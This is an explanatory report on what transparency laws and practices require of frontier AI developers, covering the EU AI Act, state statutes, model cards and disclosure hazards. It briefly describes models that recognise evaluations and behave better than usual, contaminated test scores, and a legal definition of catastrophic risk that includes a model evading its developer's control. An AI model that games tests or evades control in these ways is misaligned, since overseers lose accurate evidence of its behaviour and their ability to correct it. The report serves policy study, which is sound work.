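# What transparency requires of an AI developer

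## What the word transparency covers, and which laws now require it

In AI policy, transparency means that a company developing AI models discloses information about those models and its own conduct. The European Union and three American states now require some of this disclosure. Campaigners ask for more, and the largest companies were publishing long safety documents before any law required it. The word covers several different demands, and a company can meet one while disclosing nothing about the rest.

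A developer asked to be transparent about a new model can provide five kinds of information that have very little in common. It can publish facts about the model, such as its release date, size and intended uses. It can describe data provenance, meaning where the training data came from, on what terms, and how the developer selected and changed it. It can publish the results of evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. It can report incidents, in which the model caused harm or acted outside its limits. It can also use interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations in terms people can understand, to try to show why the model behaves as it does. For example, a developer can list all its training data without revealing whether the model can help someone build a weapon, and it can publish every test score without knowing what goes on inside the model.

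Developers also publish safety frameworks, in which they specify in advance which capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. A framework differs from the five forms above because it is a promise about conduct, but it often determines which evaluations a company runs and reports.

### The four parts of a disclosure

Every disclosure has four parts: what the developer tells, to whom, when, and how the recipient can check it. Two disclosures on the same subject can differ in the other three. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, for example, a large developer will have to publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk by the day it deploys a new model. It will also have to send a state office a summary of its assessments of the risk from using models inside the company, normally every three months,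 and this summary is exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. Outside researchers can therefore look for mistakes only in the published summary, and the confidential one may be the state's only source of information about the dangers of an unreleased model.

The part of transparency most often missing is a means of checking what developers disclose. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that developers write most of the required disclosures themselves. California's approach to this problem is called "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a set of policy principles for state officials. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, because they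 hold most of the expertise, while government bodies get the power to verify the companies' claims. Verification is less developed so far. No Californian law yet obliges a developer to accept an audit, though in September 2026, according to Moses, the governor ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on compulsory independent verification.

### Open weights, explanations and accountability

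People often confuse transparency with three related ideas. One is the release of open weights. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. Publishing them gives outsiders the model, but no account of its training data or the tests its developer ran. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on how much they disclose. The five developers of open-weight models it covers scored higher on average than the other eight, but DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both publish weights, scored only 32 and 26 out of 100.

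Explaining a single decision to the person it affects is a separate matter. If a bank turns someone down for a loan after an automated assessment, it is the bank that owes them an explanation. The EU's AI Act covers such explanations in a separate article from its rules for developers of general-purpose models. A bank can explain its decision well even if the public knows nothing about how dangerous the underlying model is.

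Accountability means that somebody has to answer for what the information reveals. Akerman, an American law firm, compares the Illinois law to federal securities law because the state requires disclosure and leaves the public and others to judge which models are good or bad. The comparison also fits the New York law, which adds that the attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to comply with its own published framework. That gives the framework some force, but the company writes it, and a vague framework is hard to violate. Private citizens cannot sue under the New York act.

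### The terms in the statutes

The laws apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. In California, New York and Illinois the threshold is 10^26 operations, and a general-purpose model above it is a "frontier model". The count also includes later rounds of training, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A company that has trained a frontier model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large" frontier developer and has more duties.

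Compute is a rough proxy for danger. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that a threshold can burden fairly benign models if it is too broad and miss risky ones if it is too narrow. But a company can estimate compute before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's technology department must advise the legislature on whether the law's definitions still fit. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists the factors it must consider, including how early a company can tell that the law covers it and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Only a handful of models exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations today, but *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites projections of about 30 by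 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

"Catastrophic risk" has an exact meaning in these statutes. California's definition, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

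- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activities of the federal government and information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. New York copied the definition almost word for word. The threshold of fifty casualties is well below the toll of the disasters that worry many researchers, so the definition covers the worst cases. But the harm must come from one incident, so the statute doesn't cover damage that builds up over thousands of small events, even if the total is large.

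### The laws as they stand in December 2026

| Law | Who is covered | Start | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of such models on the EU market; added duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
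| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers (10^26 operations); added duties above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Civil penalties, on a suit by the attorney general |

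The European rules are the broadest. They apply to any general-purpose model on the EU market. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* quotes the definition of such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The threshold for systemic risk is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that does not sign it must show by other means that it complies with the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus, mainly to postpone the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or credit.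 The proposal did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

In the United States, only California's law is already in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that it would be the country's broadest public transparency law for AI developers. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it close to the Californian text. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. The Illinois law, signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect the same day, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit start a year later. Of the three states,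 only Illinois requires annual independent third-party audits.

Crowell & Moring interpret all three laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever it is based. In practice, that means every major developer in the world. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, suspects that the states coordinated on purpose. Anthropic supported the California bill, and OpenAI endorsed the one in Illinois.

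California and New York both lowered their maximum fines before enactment. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. New York's amendment divided both ceilings by ten, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York also fines a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a required statement about its ownership and contacts, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. For a company just above the $500 million revenue line, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is far less. The European maximum of 3% grows with the company. These state fines are therefore a small threat to a large American developer, which has more to fear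 from the publicity of a lawsuit by a state attorney general.

The United States has no general federal requirement to make dangerous model behaviour or alarming new capabilities public before they cause concrete harm, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a September Reuters explainer by Merken and Scarcella (2026). Older laws apply in some cases. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its products are. But a developer that discovers something alarming in its own tests, with no data breach and no injured consumer, may have no clear obligation to tell the public.

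A House bill now before Congress, *The FRONTIER Act*, would change this. Its July 2026 text uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, writes that developers would report critical incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The federal rules would also take precedence over new state laws on audits and incident reporting. Separately, the White House directed the Federal Communications Commission in December 2025 to consider a federal reporting standard that would displace state law. Crowell & Moring doubts that such a standard would survive in court without a clear mandate from Congress.

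Disclosure has defenders across the political range. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Moses would go further and complains that no current law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. The two positions are compatible if disclosure produces the evidence on which a later standard could be based, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the Californian law on that ground.

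### How much companies disclose

The best-known measure of what companies publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. The latest edition on its website is the third, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, and the researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see no gain in a high one.

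Much of the fall from 58 to 41 may come from changes in the measurement. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several of them stricter, so a company could publish exactly what it had published before and lose points. They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and all four got low marks. Without those four, the 2025 average is about 49, which removes roughly half of the drop. Scores also depend on how many companies agree to submit reports on themselves. In 2024, 74% of the companies approached agreed, and much of the improvement that year came from facts they first made public in those reports. In 2025, only 30% agreed.

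Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost six or fewer under the same new indicators. Stricter scoring alone can hardly explain differences that large. Refusing to take part also makes a company less open, regardless of how it affects the scores.

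For anyone worried about catastrophe, a more basic limit of the Index is that most of it concerns other things. Its indicators include water use in training, the pay of data workers, the company's organisation chart and the geographic spread of users. Fourteen of the hundred deal with risks, mitigations (measures against those risks), the theft of weights or the thresholds at which a developer considers a model dangerous. Four more cover security incidents, misuse incidents, coordination with governments and the protection of whistleblowers. A company could fail all eighteen and still score 82, twice the average. Even the risk indicators are not specific to catastrophe. The 2025 edition includes under "risks" what earlier editions called limitations and trustworthiness, so results from a test for biased answers can count there alongside results on biological weapons.

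## How disclosure can reduce catastrophic risk, and how it can add to it

Disclosure can prevent a catastrophe only if someone reads it, understands it and has the power to act on it. A developer can fix or delay a model, a government can step in, or the people who would face an attack can prepare for it.

### How disclosure could prevent a catastrophe

Outside experts can find mistakes that the company missed. This prevents harm only if the company publishes enough detail to expose the mistake, someone with the right skills studies that detail, and the company or a regulator corrects the mistake before anyone is hurt. We should expect such mistakes because, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), developers get less objective feedback on a system's safety than on its capability, so they can fool themselves about safety more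 easily. Outsiders who don't share the developer's optimism may therefore contribute more to safety work than to capability work.

Transformer's 2025 article *We need to know what's happening with AI* suggests, for example, that outside experts might have spotted an error that OpenAI's tests failed to catch, an update that made its GPT-4o model sycophantic. But published results often lack the detail outsiders would need to do this. One analyst praised OpenAI for sharing its tests of biological risk, but could not tell from them whether the o1-preview model met the company's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

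Disclosure can also make promises enforceable. If a company publishes its safety rules, people can notice when it breaks them, and the legal penalty or embarrassment can be worse for the company than compliance would have been. The person who notices will often be an employee, since outsiders see little of what happens inside the company. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed making it illegal for a developer to lie about whether it follows its own framework, so that existing whistleblower protections would cover anyone who reported the lie. Anthropic also wanted the law to require publication so that companies could not withdraw their disclosures as models grew more powerful. Voluntary promises are weaker than legal requirements. Google had promised the Biden White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, but Transformer notes that the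 company released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the safety results. Some people replied that the promise had not specified a date.

Companies can also learn safety methods from each other. Engineers at a rival company can adopt a published method without any action by a regulator, but the method must work on the rival's models and the rival must be willing to accept its drawbacks. Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" provided it does not reveal too much else. He also explains that a rival might decline a freely available method because it could make the rival's system slower. If a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a company in a close race could lose its lead by choosing the safe one.

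Governments and defenders can use a warning about a dangerous capability. Transformer argues that if a company learns its model can explain new ways to make a biological weapon, biosecurity experts and officials need to know immediately. The warning helps only if it reaches them before people who would misuse the capability get access to it, and if they can act on it. Software makers can patch a flaw, but some viruses have no vaccine. In that case, the best response may be to keep the model off the market, which only the developer or a government with the legal power can do.

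### Information hazards

Spreading true information can also cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom (2011) named this risk in *Information Hazards* and catalogued about thirty kinds. A data hazard comes from exact details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such details. Sometimes just showing that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, makes others more likely to succeed at it. An attention hazard comes from pointing to one dangerous possibility among many that are already public, which saves an attacker the search.

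A single safety report could create all three. A transcript in which a model helps a tester with a pathogen contains dangerous data. A sentence confirming that the model helped conveys only the idea. A ranking of the attacks the company fears most would draw attention to them. Redaction works fairly well for the transcript but less well for the ranking, because defenders also need to know which threats are most serious.

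A developer that announces an exceptional model can also encourage theft, because thieves learn which weights are worth stealing. A full description of its security would help them succeed. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in role-playing games about an AI race, and that it often surprised players near the end. The games show what players thought of doing, so they are weak evidence about real thieves. The organisers still favoured compulsory transparency, even if only government officials received the information, because outsiders could see so little of what companies were doing. A developer can publish the standard of protection it meets and show the details of its defences to an assessor.

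Bostrom writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to proceed as though it did not exist, because the benefits of information are so much larger. Clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, since an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. Restrictions on information have often served insiders, and ignorance can be more dangerous than knowledge. The paper offers no method for identifying the cases in which a hazard is best ignored.

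### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

A published finding can help both attackers and defenders, so its effect on security depends on which side gains more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) identifies the factors that determine this. The paper responds to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose full weights OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Borrowing from computer security, critics argued that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it.

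Attackers gain little from a publication if they could have discovered its contents themselves or if they lack the skill to use it. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where they can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific insight mostly helps skilled groups that were close to discovering it, code helps less skilled groups, and weights help anyone who could not afford to train the model.

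How much disclosure helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the threat, how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can spread. Disclosing a software flaw helps them a lot, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Disclosure helps less with physical locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Disclosure helps even less with nuclear technology, since a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

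Shevlane and Dafoe argued that disclosure in AI is more like disclosing flaws in locks than flaws in software, because many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits that programmers can't patch. Criminals had already used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice. Detection offers only partial protection. The researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that articles that evaded its detector were harder to catch afterwards unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

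Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because every researcher could use it. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They agree that openness has benefits besides security, which they deliberately left out of their argument. That argument is strong against publishing weights or working methods of attack, but it gives a company hardly any reason to hide whether it ran a test or followed its own rules.

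AI has since weakened the comparison with software by making it riskier to disclose software flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reports that the model turned an already public flaw into a working attack in under a day, for less than $2,000. Skilled researchers used to need days or weeks. Defenders still benefit when a flaw is announced, but users now have much less time to install the patch.

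### What rivals do with the information

Openness about research methods can help competitors catch up. Bostrom argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest, and more companies end up near the frontier. Suppose the leader then needs six months to build and test a way of controlling its system. With several rivals close behind, it cannot pause without giving up the lead, perhaps to a less careful company.

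The main argument for this kind of openness is that it makes it harder for a small group to monopolise advanced AI. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, thought it was justified to fear such a concentration of power. Bostrom adds that early openness may add little risk, because research published long before the dangerous stage would have spread by then anyway. A developer could start open and close later. But if it can close whenever it likes, its openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits in the end.

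Merely knowing how capable rivals are has a less certain effect. In the mathematical model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), teams can finish sooner by skimping on safety, and the danger rises as they learn more about each other's capabilities. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that competitors compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but may cut corners to win when they discover they are close. However, in the experiment with human players reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also reacted to what their opponent had just done. A company that learns it is losing may therefore take more risks, though a simplified game cannot show how much more.

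A different kind of information, about whether a rival has stopped, could help companies stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until each irreversibly decides to stop. Progress raises a firm's profits at its rival's expense but also raises the risk of a disaster that ends profits for both. At some point, the percentage gain in profit from moving slightly further ahead no longer exceeds the rate at which disaster threatens. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes past that point in equilibrium. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and will no longer gain by continuing.

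If the news travels slowly enough, racing forever also becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. But faster news does not always help. When each firm also suspects that the other might never stop, better monitoring can lead each to wait for proof that its rival has stopped first. Early stopping can then disappear as an equilibrium, and it returns only once detection is fast enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again, and finds that restraint is harder to sustain if they can hide internal capabilities until deployment. The longer cheating goes undetected, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds.

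These models leave out most of the complexity of real companies, and in both papers the firms care only about profit. But they separate two kinds of information that people often demand together. A rival needs to know how far a company has got and whether it has slowed down, but it doesn't need the company's algorithms, which would help the rival race.

### Spoiled tests, unwelcome results and false reassurance

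Publishing a test can make its results unreliable. A developer can train its model on the questions, deliberately or because they end up in data collected from the internet, and a high score is then weak evidence of the underlying ability. A model that has learned what tests look like may also recognise one and behave better than usual. To reduce these risks, a developer can publish the method with a few sample questions and give the rest to outside assessors, but then the public cannot repeat the test and has to trust the assessors.

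A duty to report dangers can also discourage a company from looking for them. This fits a category in Bostrom's catalogue, the "knowing-too-much hazard", in which having information makes somebody a target. A developer with evidence that its model is dangerous may face lawsuits, bad publicity and a delayed release, while one that ran no test has nothing to report. Legislators can reduce the advantage of not testing by making certain tests compulsory, or by requiring companies to list the important tests they did not run, though neither measure forces a company to test well.

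A hundred pages of accurate results can falsely reassure a reader that a model is safe if the developer never tested for the worrying ability. Bostrom observes that when partial information causes the harm, the best response may be to provide more. Here, the developer would also disclose what it did not test and what result would have stopped the release. Even that helps only readers who can interpret it, and a longer report makes it easier for them to miss the important page.

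### One discovery at five levels of detail

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's makers. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

The least a developer can disclose is that its model can find software vulnerabilities. This gives software makers a reason to fix their code quickly, and it gives attackers only the idea of using AI to find flaws. In Anthropic's case, that idea was unlikely to stay secret for long. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, and Anthropic's previous public model had already found about 500 zero-days in open-source software.

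Scores help readers judge how urgent the problem is. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit real software vulnerabilities, and that its predecessor scored 66.6%. These numbers are almost useless to an attacker, although rivals can use them to compare their own models. The scores also need explanation, because readers would hardly infer from a 16.5-point difference a jump from 500 flaws to the "tens of thousands" that Axios says the new model could find.

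Disclosure starts to add risk as well as benefit when it covers the test method. Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026) summarises Anthropic's procedure, in which agents examined different files, starting with those most likely to contain bugs, and a final agent confirmed which findings mattered. This outline helps experts decide whether to believe the result. It also lets defenders try the procedure on their own code with a weaker model, and lets attackers try it on other people's code. The complete instructions and tools would help most readers only a little, but they would greatly help an attacker who has a good model and no good method. A developer could share them only with assessors bound to confidentiality.

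Publishing the details of unpatched software flaws adds little public benefit and sharply increases the hazard. A maintainer needs those details to fix a flaw, but almost anyone else could only use them to attack. When Anthropic described its results, more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so it withheld the details of those. It considered the rest enough to show a substantial leap in capability. The balance of benefit and hazard changes over time, and the software industry has a convention for when to disclose. Anthropic describes this as 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to update.

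A company that keeps the flaws it has found secret could exaggerate them. Anthropic partly addressed this problem by publishing hashes of some of the secret reports. A hash is a short string computed from a document. Nobody can practically reconstruct a report from its hash, so publishing the hash doesn't reveal how to exploit the flaws. When the company later releases the report, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text has not changed, and then check the company's claims against it.

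Publishing the weights would give the model to every defender, including small open-source projects that no company would choose as a partner, but also to every attacker. Attackers could remove the safeguards, and the developer could never take the model back. Anthropic instead offered access to selected partners. The programmer Simon Willison lists Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation among them, and notes that the programme included $100 million in usage credits. Limited access keeps much of the defensive benefit, but the company decides who gets protection first.

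### Total research transparency

The opposite extreme from secrecy is to let everyone see nearly everything. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, proposed this in July 2026 as part of Plan A, an arms-control agreement under which the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI. Ajeya Cotra (2026) summarises the rule in *Total research transparency would be nice*: roughly, anyone can see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that any researcher can run. Weights, customer data and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay secret, even from the researchers.

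Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that assesses dangers from AI models, finds total transparency very attractive. When METR investigated the risk of losing control of AI at several companies, it had to justify each question in advance by showing a clear connection to that risk. It could ask about dangers it already suspected but had little chance of discovering others, and it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Under total transparency, scientists could explore without knowing beforehand what would matter. Enforcement would also become easier, because researchers at competing companies, who have the expertise and the motive, could point out violations as they happened, even when a developer followed the wording of a vague rule but violated its purpose.

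The AI Futures Project also expects openness to weaken the race, since a company has little reason to look for a better algorithm if every rival will see it at once. This seems to contradict Bostrom, who expected shared algorithms to make the race closer. Both effects could occur, since each company might gain less from a discovery while more companies became able to build the most dangerous systems. Plan A would address the second effect by having the two governments limit the pace of development. Without that agreement, the same openness would give the leader's methods to everyone with enough computing power, so one company or country could not safely adopt it alone.

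Even with an agreement, secret projects could copy the published research. The AI Futures Project guesses, very roughly, that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak, compared with 14% under its strictest alternative, in which researchers would live and work inside sealed data centres. It accepts this leakage because it fears badly informed regulation more than covert projects. It also concedes that if companies couldn't hide their results, they might avoid research that could make them look bad.

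Cotra calls the proposal "a very tall order". It would destroy some of the world's most valuable intellectual property and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditing. She thinks this can achieve a great deal, though any such system would make it harder to know whether AI deserves trust. The limits she describes at METR are a drawback of that compromise.

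### Questions to put to any disclosure

- Whose decision could this information change, and does that person have the power and the time to act?
- Can the recipient understand it and check that it is true and complete?
- Could someone who wants to cause harm use it, and would they soon have it anyway?
- Does a defence exist, and how long will it take to reach the people who need it?
- Does it show rivals how far a company has got, or how to catch up?
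- Would fewer recipients, less detail or a later date keep most of the benefit?
- Does the duty to disclose reward a developer for testing badly or not at all?

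## Facts about the model: model cards, system cards and open weights

The basic facts about a model are who built it and how, its size, its purpose and its safeguards. Developers have had a standard document for these facts, the model card, since 2019, but its inventors did not design it with catastrophic risks in mind.

### From the model card to the system card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages. Most of them worked at Google, and they wanted to expose models that work worse for some groups of people than for others. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face-recognition software failed to detect her face, and later showed with other researchers that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. The documentation that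 came with the software gave buyers no warning of this. The proposed card has nine headings:

- model details, such as the maker, date, version and licence;
- intended use, including uses the model is not suited to;
- factors that may change its performance, such as groups of people, cameras or lighting;
- metrics, with the reasons for choosing them;
- evaluation data;
- training data;
- quantitative analyses;
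- ethical considerations;
- caveats and recommendations.

In the quantitative analyses, the most important part of the card, the developer reports results for each group and for combinations such as age and sex, because a model that performs well on average can still perform badly for some people. One of the two sample cards, for a program that detects smiles, showed that the program wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than other people.

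Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a developer might be unable to describe its training data, and they did not expect it to reveal proprietary training techniques. But *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found that developers often skipped the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact, though they usually filled in the one on training.

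In 2026, a frontier developer's system card is a long safety report, and reporting unequal performance between groups, the original purpose of the model card, is now a small part of it. Anthropic's card for its September models, for example, lists bias as one of several subjects in its standard safety tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on dangerous capabilities starts on page 71, after sections on harmful requests, attempts to trick the model, medical advice, false statements, alignment (whether the model does what its developer intends) and how well people can monitor its reasoning. The monitoring section is about 28 pages long, while data and training together take up roughly one.

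The name changed from "model card" to "system card" because readers cannot judge how dangerous a product is from a description of the underlying model alone. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted.

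System cards also suit different readers. Mitchell and colleagues wrote for people choosing a model, people affected by it and officials. Those readers would struggle with a system card, which mostly suits regulators and specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, one of a long series of system card reviews, observes that much of the content has to be included in case something goes wrong but is exactly what one would expect. Even specialists have trouble comparing cards from different companies. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, point out that laboratories often test different things, and may use different versions, tools or settings when they report the same test.

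### What the European form covers

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form, the most complete official list of facts about a model. A company that signs the code's transparency chapter must have all this information ready when it puts a model on the EU market. Businesses that build the model into their own products automatically receive the parts meant for them, while the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, must request its parts.

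| Subject | What the AI Office can request | What businesses building on the model receive |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Provider, model name, release dates, any earlier model it is based on, proof of authenticity | The same, without the proof of authenticity |
| Architecture | A general description of about 20 words | The same |
| Inputs and outputs | Types, such as text or images | Types and maximum sizes |
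| Size | Number of parameters, to two significant figures | A range |
| Distribution | Every channel in the EU, the level of access each gives, and the licence | The channels open to them and the type of licence |
| Use | Acceptable-use policy, intended or forbidden uses, suitable or unsuitable products | The same |
| Integration | Nothing | Technical means, hardware and software needed |
| Training process | Main stages, what the developer optimised for, and why it made its key choices | Nothing |
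| Training data | Types, sources, selection, amount, filtering, checks for illegal content and bias | Types, kinds of source, and a general account of how the developer processed the data |
| Compute | Operations used in training, to two significant figures, and training time | Nothing |
| Energy | Energy used in training, and compute used for a sample task | Nothing |

Parameters are the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. Business customers learn only which of eight ranges a model's parameter count falls into. The top range is everything above a trillion, so they cannot tell a model with just over a trillion parameters from one ten times larger. National authorities get the same range and the training compute to the nearest power of ten.

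The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of a request, and it can ask only for items strictly necessary for its work at the time. This makes it harder to use requests to search for trade secrets, but it also means the office sees nothing until it suspects a problem or at least has a task that requires the information. Recipients must keep the information confidential. Business customers can ask for more information if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limits, and the company should normally answer within 14 days. The company must also keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release.

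The public has a right to almost none of this information. The chapter requires signatories to publish only their contact details, and encourages them to consider publishing more. Separate duties cover a public summary of the training data and, for the most capable models, safety documentation. Developers don't have to complete the form for a model released under a free and open-source licence, unless it carries "systemic risk" as the Act defines it.

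### What California requires at release

California's SB 53 has a shorter list, but the whole of it is public. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must contain:

- the developer's website;
- a way for people to contact the developer;
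- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it produces;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions on its use.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its own safety framework. It can put all this in a system card. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

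The law sets no standard for the quality of these summaries. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the approach as very light-touch and says developers simply have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A smaller frontier developer can meet the whole requirement with seven brief facts, none of which concerns danger.

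Three gaps affect which models get a report. "Deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a company can use a model internally for months without publishing anything. The definition also excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, and that exclusion could cover a long trial with selected partners. Finally, the developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial enough to need a new report, which leaves much of that decision to the developer.

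### What is missing from a current card

GPT-6 Astra's system card goes well beyond the Californian list. It has sections on tests by the safety laboratory Apollo Research and by the UK government's AI Security Institute. It also has a section on OpenAI's internal use of the model, although SB 53 requires only a confidential summary of the risks from that use.

The card seems less detailed than the European form. None of its headings before the section on dangerous capabilities is about the number of parameters, the architecture or the compute used in training, and the page or so on data and training leaves little space for them. A company offering such a model in the EU must have that information on file for the AI Office, so publishing it would take hardly any extra work. Anthropic also spends little of its card on how it built the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found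 no meaningful differences between the training summary in the November card and those in earlier ones.

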